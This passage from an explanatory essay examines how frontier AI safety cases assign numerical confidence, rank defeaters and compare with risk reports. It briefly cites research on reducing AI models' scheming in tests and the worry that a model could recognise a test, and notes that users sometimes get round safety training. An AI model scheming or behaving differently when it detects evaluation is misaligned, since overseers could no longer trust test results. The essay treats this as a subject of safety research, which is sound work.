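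Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for a 2025 study, and 13 of them took a negative view of numerical methods. Diemert and Weber cite extra effort as one of the main reasons practitioners gave for not using methods of assessing confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, participants also doubted that quantitative methods produce trustworthy results. Better software could reduce the effort, but only the kind of validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for would settle the doubts about trust.

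### Uses that don't need an exact figure

Bloomfield and Rushby don't want a decision to rest on the calculated figure alone. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from SRI, where Rushby works, says "Probabilistic doubt is not used for overall decisions". It recommends using the figures to track the strong and weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments. Barrett and colleagues reached the same view after applying the older rules to the cyber template.

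An assessor can find the parts that matter most by changing one figure at a time. In the cyber fragment, the product rule gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Raising confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 70% would increase the result to 20%, while raising confidence in the evidence about revising the safety case from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 19%. If the assessor had overrated every part by the same proportion, both results would be wrong, but improving detection would still be the better use of money. The order can depend on the rule, though. Under the sum of doubts, ten extra points raise the result by the same amount whichever part they are added to, so an assessor should check whether a recommendation holds under more than one rule.

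Comparisons are most reliable between two versions of the same argument. If a developer adds a human-uplift experiment and scores the case the same way before and after, many of the errors affect both scores. Comparing a short argument with a long one is less informative because the product rule penalises the long one for its length.

Bloomfield and Rushby see another use for confidence figures in industries that demand less rigour for less dangerous systems. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, divides software into five levels according to the risk it poses. A developer of lower-risk software could use the figures to decide which tests to relax first.

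Confidence figures can also help a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the safety case. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (probability of being sustained + impact) / effort

Probability, impact and effort are all numbers between 0 and 1, and a developer can give each a weight. Impact is the gain in confidence in the top claim if the developer refutes the defeater. In one example, the defeater that novel attacks can go undetected for weeks has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The defeater that executives under pressure may ignore the shutdown protocol scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first.

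Adding probability to impact can rank a trivial defeater above a serious one. Suppose the trivial defeater has an 80% chance of being sustained and an impact of 0.02, while the serious one has a 20% chance and an impact of 0.6. If both need an effort of 0.5, dividing each sum by effort gives the trivial defeater 1.64 and the serious one 1.60. Barrett and colleagues notice that impact counts for little in their example and suggest testing different weights. It would be simpler to multiply probability by impact before dividing by effort, which gives the trivial defeater 0.03 and the serious one 0.24. Impact should then mean how far confidence would fall if the defeater were sustained, since the developer has estimated the probability that it will be.

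### What developers report instead

Frontier AI developers mostly describe risk in words and categories. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the vast majority of analyses in AI safety cases are qualitative. Developers' safety policies rely on named levels, such as Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra met, is similar. When a model reaches one of these, the developer is supposed to add safeguards.

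Feakins and colleagues compare these levels to the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use in other industries. There, a risk assessment determines how far engineers must reduce a risk, and industry standards define the levels. Frontier AI has no comparable standards yet, so each developer decides what its own levels require.

The percentages developers publish usually measure something other than confidence. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, who reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A decision-maker would also want to know how confident the researchers are that the rate will stay below 1% after deployment, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

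Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of the dangers of both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers were seriously concerned about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. A developer can guard against both mistakes by publishing a numerical range and the reasons for it.

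Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives four ratings together: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement among independent experts, and the calculated confidence. In their mock-up for the cyber case, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. They also advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, because people take more risks when told that a drug has a 90% chance of no side effects than when told that it has a 10% chance of causing them.

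An executive could read all four ratings and still not understand the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Developers now work under more time pressure and can have AI systems write documents that look coherent. The paper proposes that decision-makers document their understanding and show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. An executive who has read that confidence is 95% might have to say what would happen to the figure if elicitation had been poor. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

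To write their own safety cases, companies that build products on frontier models would also need a safety case for the model itself, and the same paper reports that frontier developers do not currently provide these. In the paper's trial, a fictional robotics company had to start from DeepMind's published argument about scheming, with all the weaknesses the external review had found in it.

### Safety cases or risk reports

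Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They say AI safety cases typically argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise, they warn, the safety case may become "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision somebody has already made.

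Evidence from development could also make the numbers more defensible, because it would give assessors a basis for their confidence before any test. A developer that had removed information about biological weapons from its training data would have reason to expect a low score on a weapons test. Feakins and colleagues accept that such measures are incomplete, since training data is too large to clean completely and users can sometimes get round later safety training. They don't estimate how much confidence each measure should add, so assessors would still have to judge that themselves.

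They do describe a way to make decisions without an exact figure for the total risk. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how much each measure would reduce the risk, and the methods in a safety case are better for estimating such differences than for estimating absolute risk. But the rule can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model would still be very dangerous after every practicable measure, somebody has to be able to decide against releasing it.

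Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for a different reason. He expects that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will get worse at noticing when it isn't. He also doubts that companies will be able to write strong safety cases for very capable systems within a few years, or that they will voluntarily slow down if they can't. He would prefer them to publish risk reports, which set out the evidence on both sides and estimate the risk. Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, also favours risk reports for now. They take less work, and governments may be more willing to require them because they don't block a release. He still credits safety cases with improving his thinking about AI risk. Anthropic has built the 2026 version of its safety policy around risk reports.

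Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint repeats an old one about paper safety. This answers the charge that safety cases neglect evidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. They also criticise a proposal to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, but that decision doesn't count against risk reports, because their writers don't have to argue for either side.

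The two kinds of document also need different parts of the risk formula. A safety case can succeed by showing that R(ok) is small and P(ok) is high, so its author has little reason to consider what happens if the argument is wrong. A risk report has to estimate the total risk, which requires estimating R(not ok) as well. That term contributed nearly all the risk in the example of one in 2,000.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If confidence comes out at 60%, the developer has failed to make its case and shouldn't release the model. A developer that writes a risk report instead can publish the same 60%, explain it honestly and release the model anyway. A safety case is therefore the better document when a regulator or an independent board can refuse a release. When nobody can, a failed safety case may go unpublished, while a risk report at least lets outsiders see how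 much risk the developer has decided to take.
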